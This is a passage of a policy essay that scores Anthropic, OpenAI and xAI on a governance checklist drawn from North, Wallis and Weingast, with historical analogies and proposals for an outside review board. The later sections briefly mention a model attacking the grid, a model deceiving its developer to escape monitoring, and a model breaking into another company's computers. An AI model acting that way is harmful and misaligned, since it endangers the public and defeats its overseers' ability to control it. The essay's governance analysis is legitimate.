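North, Wallis and Weingast offer no such scale, so this one is new, and nobody has tried it on past cases. It gives most of its points for whether a rule has been used, because wording alone is a poor guide. OpenAI's board had a written right to dismiss the company's chief executive, but when it did so, the dismissal lasted only five days.

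The scale disadvantages young companies because one with excellent but untested rules gets a 1, the same score as an older company whose rules failed when someone relied on them. An assessor should therefore write "untested" or "overturned" beside each 1.

Questions 1d and 2b are only about use, so a written rule alone earns no points. On these two questions, a score of 1 means that a rule or promise was tested and partly held. One event can raise only one question's score above 1, because otherwise a single famous lawsuit could raise half the scores.

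The assessor gives a range where the evidence is thin and "unknown" where it is missing. For now, an unknown counts as anything from 0 to 2. None of the three developers can score a 3, because Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk still run the companies they ran when the present rules were adopted.

### Why the lowest condition counts

North and colleagues say repeatedly that the conditions are matters of degree, which justifies a scale. But they also call all three necessary for extensive impersonal dealings among elites (p. 151), so a high score on one condition should not make up for a low score on another. The overall result is therefore the lowest of the three condition scores:

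Result = min(C₁, C₂, C₃)

Each condition's score, C, is the average of the scores on its four questions. Suppose a developer scores 2.5 on rule of law for elites, 2.5 on perpetual life and 0.5 on control of its models. Its overall result is 0.5, the lowest of the three scores, rather than their average of 1.83.

Averaging the scores within a condition is acceptable because the four questions cover different signs of the same thing, and the theory doesn't require every sign to be present. The one exception is that the score on 3a cannot exceed the score on 3d, because tight command without outside discipline is dangerous.

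A critic could call the minimum too severe. North and colleagues write that a natural state with elite rule of law and lasting organisations, but divided armies, has a narrower range of impersonal relationships, not that it has none (pp. 153–154). A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, would give the developer in the example 1.46. That is a defensible compromise, but it still lets a good charter compensate for uncontrolled models. The minimum also gives the same result to a developer that scores 0.5 on every condition and one that scores 0.5 on a single condition and higher on the others. An assessor should always publish the three condition scores next to the result.

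### The three scorecards

There is much less public evidence on SpaceX's xAI than on the other two developers. Some of it comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies. xAI did not answer the institute's survey for this edition, and the experts found that xAI's safety framework named no decision-maker or oversight body.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
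|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Does a body that the leader cannot remove decide disputes? | 1: Founders cannot remove the trust's directors; untested | 1–2: A judge decided Musk's lawsuit, but the board could not make Altman's dismissal last | 1: Courts can hear shareholders' suits, but Musk can replace the directors |
| 1b. Do holders of the same right get the same treatment? | 0–1: Class A shares carry equal terms, but some investor agreements are private | 0–1: Microsoft has contract rights that other shareholders cannot get | Unknown: depends on SpaceX's agreements with investors |
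| 1c. Does changing a rule need the consent of someone it does not bind? | 1: Founders need a board they do not control to change the charter | 2: Two attorneys general pressed OpenAI into keeping its nonprofit in control | 0: SpaceX can rewrite xAI's charter, and Musk controls SpaceX |
| 1d. Has a rule gone against the most powerful person and held? | 0: No known case | 1: OpenAI's leaders gave up part of their plan in a bargain | 0: No known case |
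| 2a. Is everyone unable to dissolve, merge or recharter the company alone? | 1: No founder can do it alone; untested | 1: Altman cannot do it alone | 0: Musk can, while he has most of SpaceX's votes |
| 2b. Have promises survived new leaders or higher costs? | 1: The trust got its promised board majority, but the promise to pause went | 0–1: OpenAI has not shown that it supplied the computing power it pledged to safety | 0: xAI gave up its public benefit status after about a year |
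| 2c. Must a second lasting body consent to fundamental changes? | 1: The trust acts through its directors, but a large coalition can change the trust | 1: The nonprofit must approve, but most directors sit on both boards | 0: Musk can replace a board that refuses |
| 2d. Do powers belong to offices? | 0–1: Trustees' votes do, but the founders' votes belong to seven named people | 1: The foundation's powers do not depend on who leads it | 0: Control belongs to Musk personally |
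| 3a. Is access to the strongest models under one known authority? | 1: Executives control access, but outsiders cannot see who has it | 1: Executives control access, but outsiders cannot see who has it | 0–1: Musk is in command, but the safety framework names no decision-maker |
| 3b. Are major decisions separate from running the work? | 0: Management can stop and restart training by itself | 1: A committee can stop a release, though perhaps not internal use | 0: No known body checks management |
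| 3c. Do outsiders to the work appoint and dismiss safety chiefs? | Unknown: no public rule on dismissal | Unknown: no public rule on dismissal | Unknown: no public rule on dismissal |
| 3d. Can people without access penalise misuse? | 0–1: Trustees can replace directors but may never learn of misuse | 1: California can go to court over OpenAI's promises | Unknown: customers' contracts may include penalties |

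Anthropic's score of 1 on 2c takes into account that the trust needs additional approval for one of its four board seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's attempt to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If it does, the employees decide by vote.

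The seat matters because the trust has a majority of only one. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, and if it rejected a candidate the founders disliked, employees would decide whether the trust got its fourth director. Anthropic's filing creates a special class of shares for employees and excludes the founders from it, which should keep them from voting as staff. But OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in 2023, so the trust cannot count on winning such a vote.

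OpenAI's score of 1 on 3b is based on the nonprofit's safety committee, and it could easily be lower. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a separate internal panel that reviews risks. The experts also noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

| | Rule of law for elites | Perpetual life | Control of dangerous models | Result |
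|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.75 |
| OpenAI | 1–1.5 | 0.75–1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.75–1 |
| xAI | 0.25–0.75 | 0 | 0–1.25 | 0 |

No developer's result is above 1, which means that on its weakest condition each has at best the equivalent of written rules that nobody has successfully used. xAI's three unknowns do not affect its result, because it scores 0 on perpetual life regardless of the terms of SpaceX's contracts.

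OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic largely because people have challenged it. Without Musk's lawsuit and the intervention of the two attorneys general, OpenAI would have the same range as Anthropic on rule of law for elites, and California would have no agreement to enforce. The scale measures whether rules have bound a company's leaders, and OpenAI's leaders had to change a plan they wanted. This may seem unfair to Anthropic, whose founders have not fallen out in public. A gap this small is not a reason to trust OpenAI's leaders more.

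Anthropic could narrow its score range by publishing documents. If it showed that only directors elected by the trust could dismiss its security chief, its score on 3c would become 1, and the bottom of its range for control of models would rise from 0 to 0.25. Using such a rule against management would count for more than publishing it.

The government's conduct should be recorded beside these scores. The entry is the same for all three companies: courts are independent and some state laws are general, but the federal government decides largely case by case on releasing the most powerful models. Anthropic's entry can add that it challenged the Pentagon in court. Scoring the government's conduct as a fourth condition could pull all three companies' minimum scores down to the same number and hide the differences between them. For the same reason, laws such as California's SB 53, which apply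 to every large developer, do not raise anyone's score on 3d.

### Would a second assessor agree?

These scores come from a single reading of the evidence. A second assessor should score the same documents without seeing these scores, giving one best score wherever the table has a range and treating "unknown" as its own category. The two assessors can then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance.

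Suppose they agree on 9 of the 12 questions for one developer, or 0.75. Some of that agreement would happen even if each had handed out scores at random. Say the first assessor gave four 0s, four 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the second gave five 0s, four 1s, two 2s and one 3. The chance that both would give a 0 to the same question is 4/12 × 5/12. Adding the equivalent figures for the other scores gives (20 + 16 + 6 + 1)/144, or about 0.30. So:

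κ = (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. By common rules of thumb 0.64 is fairly good, but with only twelve questions, a rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Scoring all three developers would give 36 pairs of scores and, at the same level of agreement, narrow the interval to roughly 0.44 to 0.85. Even that interval is too narrow, because answers about the same company tend to be correlated.

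Plain kappa also counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 2. Weighted kappa suits this scale better because it penalises larger gaps more.

Disagreements between assessors are often more useful than the score. On 3b, for instance, a second assessor might give Anthropic a 1 because its safety framework has a Responsible Scaling Officer and provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. The first assessor would answer that neither can stop a training run. They would then need to find out what the officer can refuse, which is a factual question. If they still disagreed, they should publish both scores.

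High agreement does not make the scores correct, however. Two assessors who rely on the same misleading press summary will make the same mistake.

### How scoring goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to score a developer on its documents alone. xAI ended its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, but the Future of Life Institute reports that it still described itself as one in court filings from November 2024 to May 2025. An assessor who accepted those filings would have credited xAI with a public purpose it no longer had. Even a genuine purpose may require little of a company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) finds that Anthropic's filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise.

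Short descriptions of a document can mislead too. Anthropic's trustees could stop a company decision only through the directors they elect, but Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop such decisions. Someone who read only that description might give Anthropic a 2 on question 2c.

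A leader's good character should not raise a developer's score either. Amodei's decision to delay training was probably sincere, but it should not count toward Anthropic's score on 3b, because a leader's restraint is hard to predict even for people who follow the company closely. In late October, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from bringing in outside evaluators. About five weeks later, Amodei announced the delay. That surprise was welcome, but the next could be unwelcome, and no rule would prevent it.

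The same discipline protects people the assessor dislikes. The votes Musk holds lower xAI's score, and they would lower it even if someone the assessor admired held them. His reputation should not lower it further.

Private agreements are harder to guard against, because an assessor may not know they exist. loops found that earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either 61 percent of the directors or one particular director, elected by investors, to approve certain matters. Those matters were listed in an agreement that Anthropic had not published, so a reader of the charter could not tell what the director's special powers covered. The charter no longer contains that provision, but loops thinks an unpublished agreement on investors' rights probably still gives the director some powers.

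Public explanations can't replace a missing agreement. The outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Their account helps explain what the company intended, but a court would apply the trust agreement itself. When a missing agreement could change an answer, the assessor should widen the range and name the agreement, so that the company knows what to publish.

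Finally, an assessor may mistake the absence of a crisis for a pass. North and colleagues warn that many societies have "the appearance of civilian government" while military rule remains a real possibility (p. 170). OpenAI looked similar on 16 November 2023, the day before its board dismissed Altman. On this scale, the board would have scored 1 that day, marked "untested".

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at Anthropic can say no when its mission and its commercial interests conflict. The trust and the founders have not had a public fight over this, so nobody outside knows whether the trust would win. The lack of a public fight could mean that the rules work, that the founders and trustees happen to agree, or that the trustees avoid fights they expect to lose.

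Because the scoring rewards use, a chief executive could stage a defeat by letting the board overrule him on a minor product, then cite the vote as proof of his accountability. A score of 2 therefore requires evidence that he resisted the decision or lost something he wanted to keep because of it.

### Comparison with existing ratings

The Future of Life Institute's latest index gives Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and xAI an F. The doorstep checklist also ranks xAI lowest, but it ranks OpenAI above Anthropic, mainly because it measures different things from the index.

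Only one of the index's four governance indicators covers a company's structure, specifically whether its legal form, ownership and directors' duties let it put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. These three matter for 3d but are little help in judging who can overrule a founder.

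The policy analysis scores each developer from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averages 5.7, OpenAI 5.4 and xAI 1.0. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar averages but very different scores on some items. OpenAI gets 10 and Anthropic 0 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors, an item especially relevant to powerful leaders. Anthropic gets 10 and OpenAI 0 for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous employee.

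Timing also explains part of the gap, because the B does not reflect the founders' new power. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost five months before Anthropic's filing set out the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes. It also reused its description of Anthropic's structure from the previous summer's edition.

The index has advantages over a checklist filled in by one person. Seven specialists take part, although not all grade every domain, and the institute publishes the evidence they see. The index looks at conduct as well as policy. For example, the reviewers found that OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its written rules. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the reviewers agreed.

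In the whistleblowing analysis, missing information counts as 0. That gives companies a reason to disclose, but a company that says nothing gets the same score as one with no protections. The institute acknowledges the wider problem that poor transparency is difficult to tell apart from poor practice. A range from 0 to 2 allows for both possibilities, though it puts less pressure on a secretive company to disclose.

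The index also averages its grades. Reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades in each of six domains, then averages the domains. Anthropic's overall grade is a C+ and OpenAI's is a C+ or a C, depending on which part of the index one reads. If the lowest domain grade set the overall grade instead, both would get a D+, for their plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Averaging is not an error in the index, because the institute doesn't claim that every domain is necessary, but it allows good public documentation to raise a company's grade while its plan for controlling such systems remains weak.

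Investors' ratings measure something different again. Before Anthropic's filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) rated the company's governance 8.0 and said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing came out. It did not yet know whether the founders would get control through special shares or whether the trust would keep its status. Publishing a range was sensible, but 8.0 was close to the top of it, as if PitchBook expected most of the unknowns to turn out well.

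Judging by past returns, an investor could also reasonably prefer a founder whom nobody can outvote, even though that lowers a developer's score on this checklist. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

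## What passing would mean for people outside the company

A developer could get full marks on the checklist and still owe nothing to the people its models affect. If one of its models attacked the grid and a hospital lost power, passing would give the hospital's patients no new way to hold the company accountable.

The conditions govern relations among insiders. In 2006 North and colleagues argued that all three are consistent with the logic of a natural state. Lasting organisations, for example, are "a natural vehicle for limiting entry", since a company can hold a monopoly for longer than a merchant's lifetime. Meeting the conditions can therefore make a closed elite richer and safer, but insiders need some further reason to let other people in.

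### Four mechanisms for widening access

North and colleagues look for that reason in "transition mechanisms", arrangements that leave most of the elite better off as access widens. They name four: government revenue, regulation, representation, and competition with other countries.

The Massachusetts bank tax is their main example of the revenue mechanism. Wallis, Sylla and Legler (1994), in *The Interaction of Taxation and Regulation in Nineteenth-Century U.S. Banking*, explain why a tax and a shareholding pull a government in opposite directions. If a state taxes an industry's output, Q, at a rate t, its revenue is:

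V = tQ

Letting in more firms raises output, so the state gains. If the state instead owns a share t of the industry's profits, its revenue is:

V = t(pQ − c(Q))

Here p is the price and c(Q) is the cost of production. Each new firm pushes the price down, which tends to cost the state money.

American states mostly behaved as this predicts. Pennsylvania owned bank shares, drew roughly 40 percent of its revenue from the dividends between 1795 and 1825, and restricted new charters. Massachusetts taxed bank capital at 1 percent a year from 1812. Between 1819 and 1828 it chartered more than fifty banks, while New York, whose ruling party reserved charters for its allies, chartered ten. Maryland restricted entry while it owned bank stock and encouraged entry after it sold the stock and taxed capital.

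Two papers that Wallis co-wrote give different reasons why Massachusetts adopted the tax. The 2006 paper says the state meant it to limit entry. *Banks, Politics, and Political Parties* (Lu and Wallis 2017) describes it as a way to return some of the banks' profits to taxpayers. In either case, the state did not adopt the tax to open banking to everyone.

Lu and Wallis also give more weight to a fight between parties. For about thirty years the Federalists denied bank charters to their Democratic-Republican rivals, some of whom were rich and powerful. When the rivals took control in 1811, they chartered two banks of their own and threatened to close 22 of the 23 existing ones. Both parties now knew that they could lose their banks if they lost an election. The Federalists soon returned to power but kept their rivals' rule that all future charters must carry the same terms. An 1829 law required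 the state to extend any new privilege for one bank to all the others.

Ordinary people gained less from this than the number of banks suggests. Until the late 1840s, nearly every bank whose directors are known had a past or future legislator on its board. When a general law in the 1850s let anyone open a bank, only four new banks used it. Lu and Wallis conclude that the earlier opening was "access that only elites took advantage of".

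For an AI developer, the revenue mechanism widens access to products. Anthropic earns more by selling Claude to more people, but it doesn't have to give those customers any say in how it trains or releases models. The mechanism matters more for governments, because a treasury that taxed computing power would gain from having more developers, while one that owned shares in a developer would gain from protecting it against competitors.

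This is a reason to be cautious about public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes running the companies' research like national laboratories and their computing like public utilities. Congress would then oversee the research, giving voters more influence than they have now. But if the government came to rely on the profits, officials would have the same reason Pennsylvania had to keep competitors out. Congress could reduce that temptation by funding the laboratories from general taxes.

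Regulation can also open access by accident. In the fourteenth century, England created a state monopoly on exporting raw wool but let anyone produce it. Aristocrats owned most of the sheep, so they lost little at first, but the rule left room for later competitors. Testing requirements could have a similar side effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Established developers may like such rules partly because newcomers would struggle to afford compliance. The rules would still create testers whose records courts and legislators could use, unless the law kept those records secret.

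Representation can grow from small beginnings, as it did in Parliament, but Anthropic's sale of shares to the public gave outsiders little of it, because buyers cannot outvote the founders on most matters. The sale helped outsiders mainly by forcing disclosure. The public learned the details of the founders' power from the filing, and shareholders can sue over false statements in it. Stronger votes for shareholders would not necessarily help anyone else. The East India Company's shareholders, for example, had real voting power and used it to ask for more money.

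Competition between countries opened politics to more people when rulers needed large numbers of them to fight. North and colleagues mention the Greek hoplites, citizen infantry whose military importance helped them gain political rights. AI may have the opposite effect if, as Hadshar fears, leaders come to depend on fewer people. Rivalry with China has also made the Trump administration reluctant to regulate, according to Axios. But competition for researchers gives staff some bargaining power for now.

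None of the four mechanisms gives founders a strong reason to share decisions with the public. Regulation comes closest, because it doesn't depend on founders wanting to share them.

### How the English Crown made its promises believable

Founders might still accept limits if the limits made their promises more valuable. The best-known historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

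*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) begins with the risk of lending to a king. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for years, cut the rate to 8 percent without the lenders' agreement, and repaid them only in 1628.

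A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this reason fails when his survival is at stake, because he then cares much less about future loans. A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose a king owes L, and being able to borrow is worth v to him every year from next year on. If he values a pound next year at a fraction δ of a pound today, he gains by repaying when:

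vδ/(1 − δ) ≥ L

In peacetime, with δ at 0.9, his future borrowing is worth nine times v. In a desperate war, with δ at 0.5, it is worth only v. He would therefore repay a debt of five times v in peacetime but default on it in the war. Similarly, a developer's reputation restrains the company least when a competitor is about to overtake it, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast call this settlement self-enforcing because both sides had reasons to keep it. The king's opponents had already removed Charles I and James II, so a threat to remove another was believable. In return for its new powers, Parliament supplied enough tax revenue for William to fight France.

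Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

Sussman and Yafeh dispute the link with interest rates in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper that borrows the title. They found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high for decades after 1688, and that rates rose and fell with wars and political instability. If they are right, lenders took much longer to trust the new arrangements. The growth in borrowing is stronger evidence of trust, because people had to be willing to lend those sums, but the war with France would have increased borrowing under any constitution.

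The settlement also protected a narrow group. North and Weingast stress that Parliament represented wealth holders, who gained a veto over changes that could hurt them. Most English people still had no vote. The Crown's opponents forced these limits on it, and North and Weingast think those opponents might well have failed if the king had commanded a standing army.

### Hall's constitution for a company

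Andrew Hall applies this history to AI in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He admires the content of the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, but objects that Anthropic also interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it. He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, a tolerant and well-read king whose values did not bind his successors.

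Hall draws three principles from political history. Power should be divided, as it was among the consuls, senate and assemblies of republican Rome. Limits should be self-enforcing, as in England after 1688. Institutions should outlast the people who create them. This third principle is close to the second doorstep condition, but Hall wants more than order among insiders. He asks when society can overrule Anthropic and when the company's employees can stop a release.

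As a first step, he proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only task would be to prevent an AI dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, release decisions and internal deliberations. The board, or an employee petition with enough support, could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review.

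Such a board would raise Anthropic's score from 0 to 1 on question 3b, about separating major decisions from the people who run the work. The score would rise to 2 the first time the board held back a model that management wanted to release and the delay lasted. The contract would have to define "deployment" to include use inside the company.

Ninety days is about twice as long as the pretraining delay Amodei announced in November. Since leading developers are often only a few months apart, a company could lose its lead by waiting that long. Hall argues that binding limits may still make up for this by attracting researchers and earning trust, much as England outcompeted its rivals after 1688.

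The comparison with England is weakest for people outside the company. The Crown made its promises to lenders, who could refuse to lend if they did not believe it. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model usually have nothing the developer needs. Investors do, but they have funded Anthropic without such a board. A developer gains from credible promises to its investors, staff and large customers, but these promises protect the public only when those groups want what the public wants.

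Hall's board would also lack Parliament's two main sources of power, since it could neither withhold money nor remove Anthropic's leaders. The contract would therefore need penalties that someone else could enforce.

### What fear of losing power adds

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution gave poorer men the vote instead of money. They argue that the poor had no reason to expect payments to continue once the danger passed. The vote was a believable promise because it let the poor set taxes themselves.

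In their model, the elite faces a serious threat of revolution with probability q in each period. Suppose that the poor earn 10 without help and 14 when the rich pay as much as they can, and that a revolution would give them 12 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, an offer of payments only when the threat is present is worth an average of:

10 + 4 × [1 − 0.9(1 − q)]

This reaches 12 when q is about 0.44. If threats are more frequent than that, the poor expect payments often enough to accept them, and the elite keeps power. If threats are rarer, payments will not satisfy the poor, and the elite has to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

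The revolutions of 1848 offer some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The timing fits, although the reforms could have had other causes. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that changing values and competition within the elite played some part.

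The two theories predict different behaviour from founders. If founders accept limits because they gain from making credible promises, they should do so when investors, researchers or customers would otherwise stay away. If they accept limits out of fear, they should accept lasting ones when they face a serious threat that will soon pass, and make temporary concessions when the pressure is constant.

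OpenAI's restructuring fits the second prediction. Two attorneys general had unusual power while the company needed them not to object, and California used that moment to get an agreement that OpenAI cannot end alone. A promise to consult officials would have been worth much less once the restructuring was complete. By contrast, Anthropic faces continual criticism from protesters and some of its own staff, and it can reverse most of its recent safety measures. But fear doesn't explain why Anthropic's founders let its trust elect a majority of the board when nobody was visibly forcing them to. They may have wanted to reassure staff and investors, or they may have believed in the idea.

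Legal pressure seems the most dependable kind for outsiders, because an attorney general can act even when investors and staff side with the founders. Staff can restrain a company's leaders or protect them, and OpenAI's employees brought Altman back after the board fired him. Voters have to work through legislators and officials. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the months after a serious accident would be the time to demand permanent rules, since voluntary pledges could lapse once public anger faded.

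They assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. But a company can amend its charter or let a contract expire, so a concession by its founders lasts only if changing it requires the consent of someone they don't control.

### Objections to an outside board

Competitors might refuse to bind themselves, and a developer that delayed its own models would then lose ground to less careful ones. Hall offers several answers. A well-designed board might slow development very little, and the first company to accept one could embarrass the others into following. Anthropic could also promise to accept outside review with the power to halt releases, on the condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept it too. That condition makes the promise easier to make, but each company can avoid acting on it by waiting for the others. Since the leaders of all three already support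 outside testing, they could show that they mean it by signing at the same time.

In *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a later Free Systems essay, Hall argues that every leading developer has to join. He discusses Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected organisations test Claude Mythos before a public release. OpenAI launched its own programme instead and indirectly criticised Anthropic for choosing the participants. Hall's model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident because another meltdown would have hurt them all. Cloud companies could penalise developers that refuse to join by hosting only certified AI models.

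Hall recognises that such a body could become a cartel whose members make competitors beg for licences. In North and colleagues' terms, that would be a limited access order run by the developers. Published tests that any company can take would reduce this risk, especially if the members did not mark one another's results.

Hall also concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate frontier models. This is a serious objection to a board that certifies models as safe, but a board that can only delay them needs less expertise. It has to recognise when a question deserves independent review, and employees who understand the model can raise that question by petition. Access may be the more urgent problem, because even excellent experts cannot investigate an incident they never hear about. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of the July hacking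 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them.

The hardest objection is that the board would lack legitimacy because nobody would have elected its members. Hall helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what users may post. Just Security criticises that board for having originated within the company and calls for several independent bodies, including watchdogs and councils of users. An AI developer could partly answer this objection by letting outside institutions choose its board's members. It could also publish the board's decisions, as Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* recommends, so that the public could criticise them and hold the board to its own precedents.

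An unelected board has a better claim to delay a model for 90 days than to decide permanently what everyone may use. A delay gives courts and elected officials time to act, but it would achieve little if they had no power to act when the 90 days ended.

A board also needs protection from the company it checks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient. It cites OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after saying for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI.

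Hall suggests using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that publicly joins a code and then ignores it may be deceiving consumers, and the commission can take it to court. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body that uses this approach, has issued more than 120 compliance actions. But the commission can choose not to act, and a developer that openly leaves the code may no longer be deceiving anyone.

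### Duties that developers already owe outsiders

Incident-reporting laws already create duties that a developer cannot cancel. They give outsiders less direct power than a right to sue would, because the reports go to officials, who decide whether to enforce the rules.

| Law | What a developer must report | Who can enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, without undue delay | The European Commission |
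| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general |

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of these models must also keep track of serious incidents and report possible corrective measures. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules, but cannot impose a penalty themselves.

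California's definition is narrower in some respects. Losing control of a model generally counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue if the company retaliates. Without their reports, officials may depend on the developer to tell them about its own failures.

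A member of the public who is harmed may still be able to sue for damages under ordinary law. To win, they would probably have to prove which model caused the harm and what the developer knew, but the best evidence may be in an incident report that only the developer and a regulator have seen.
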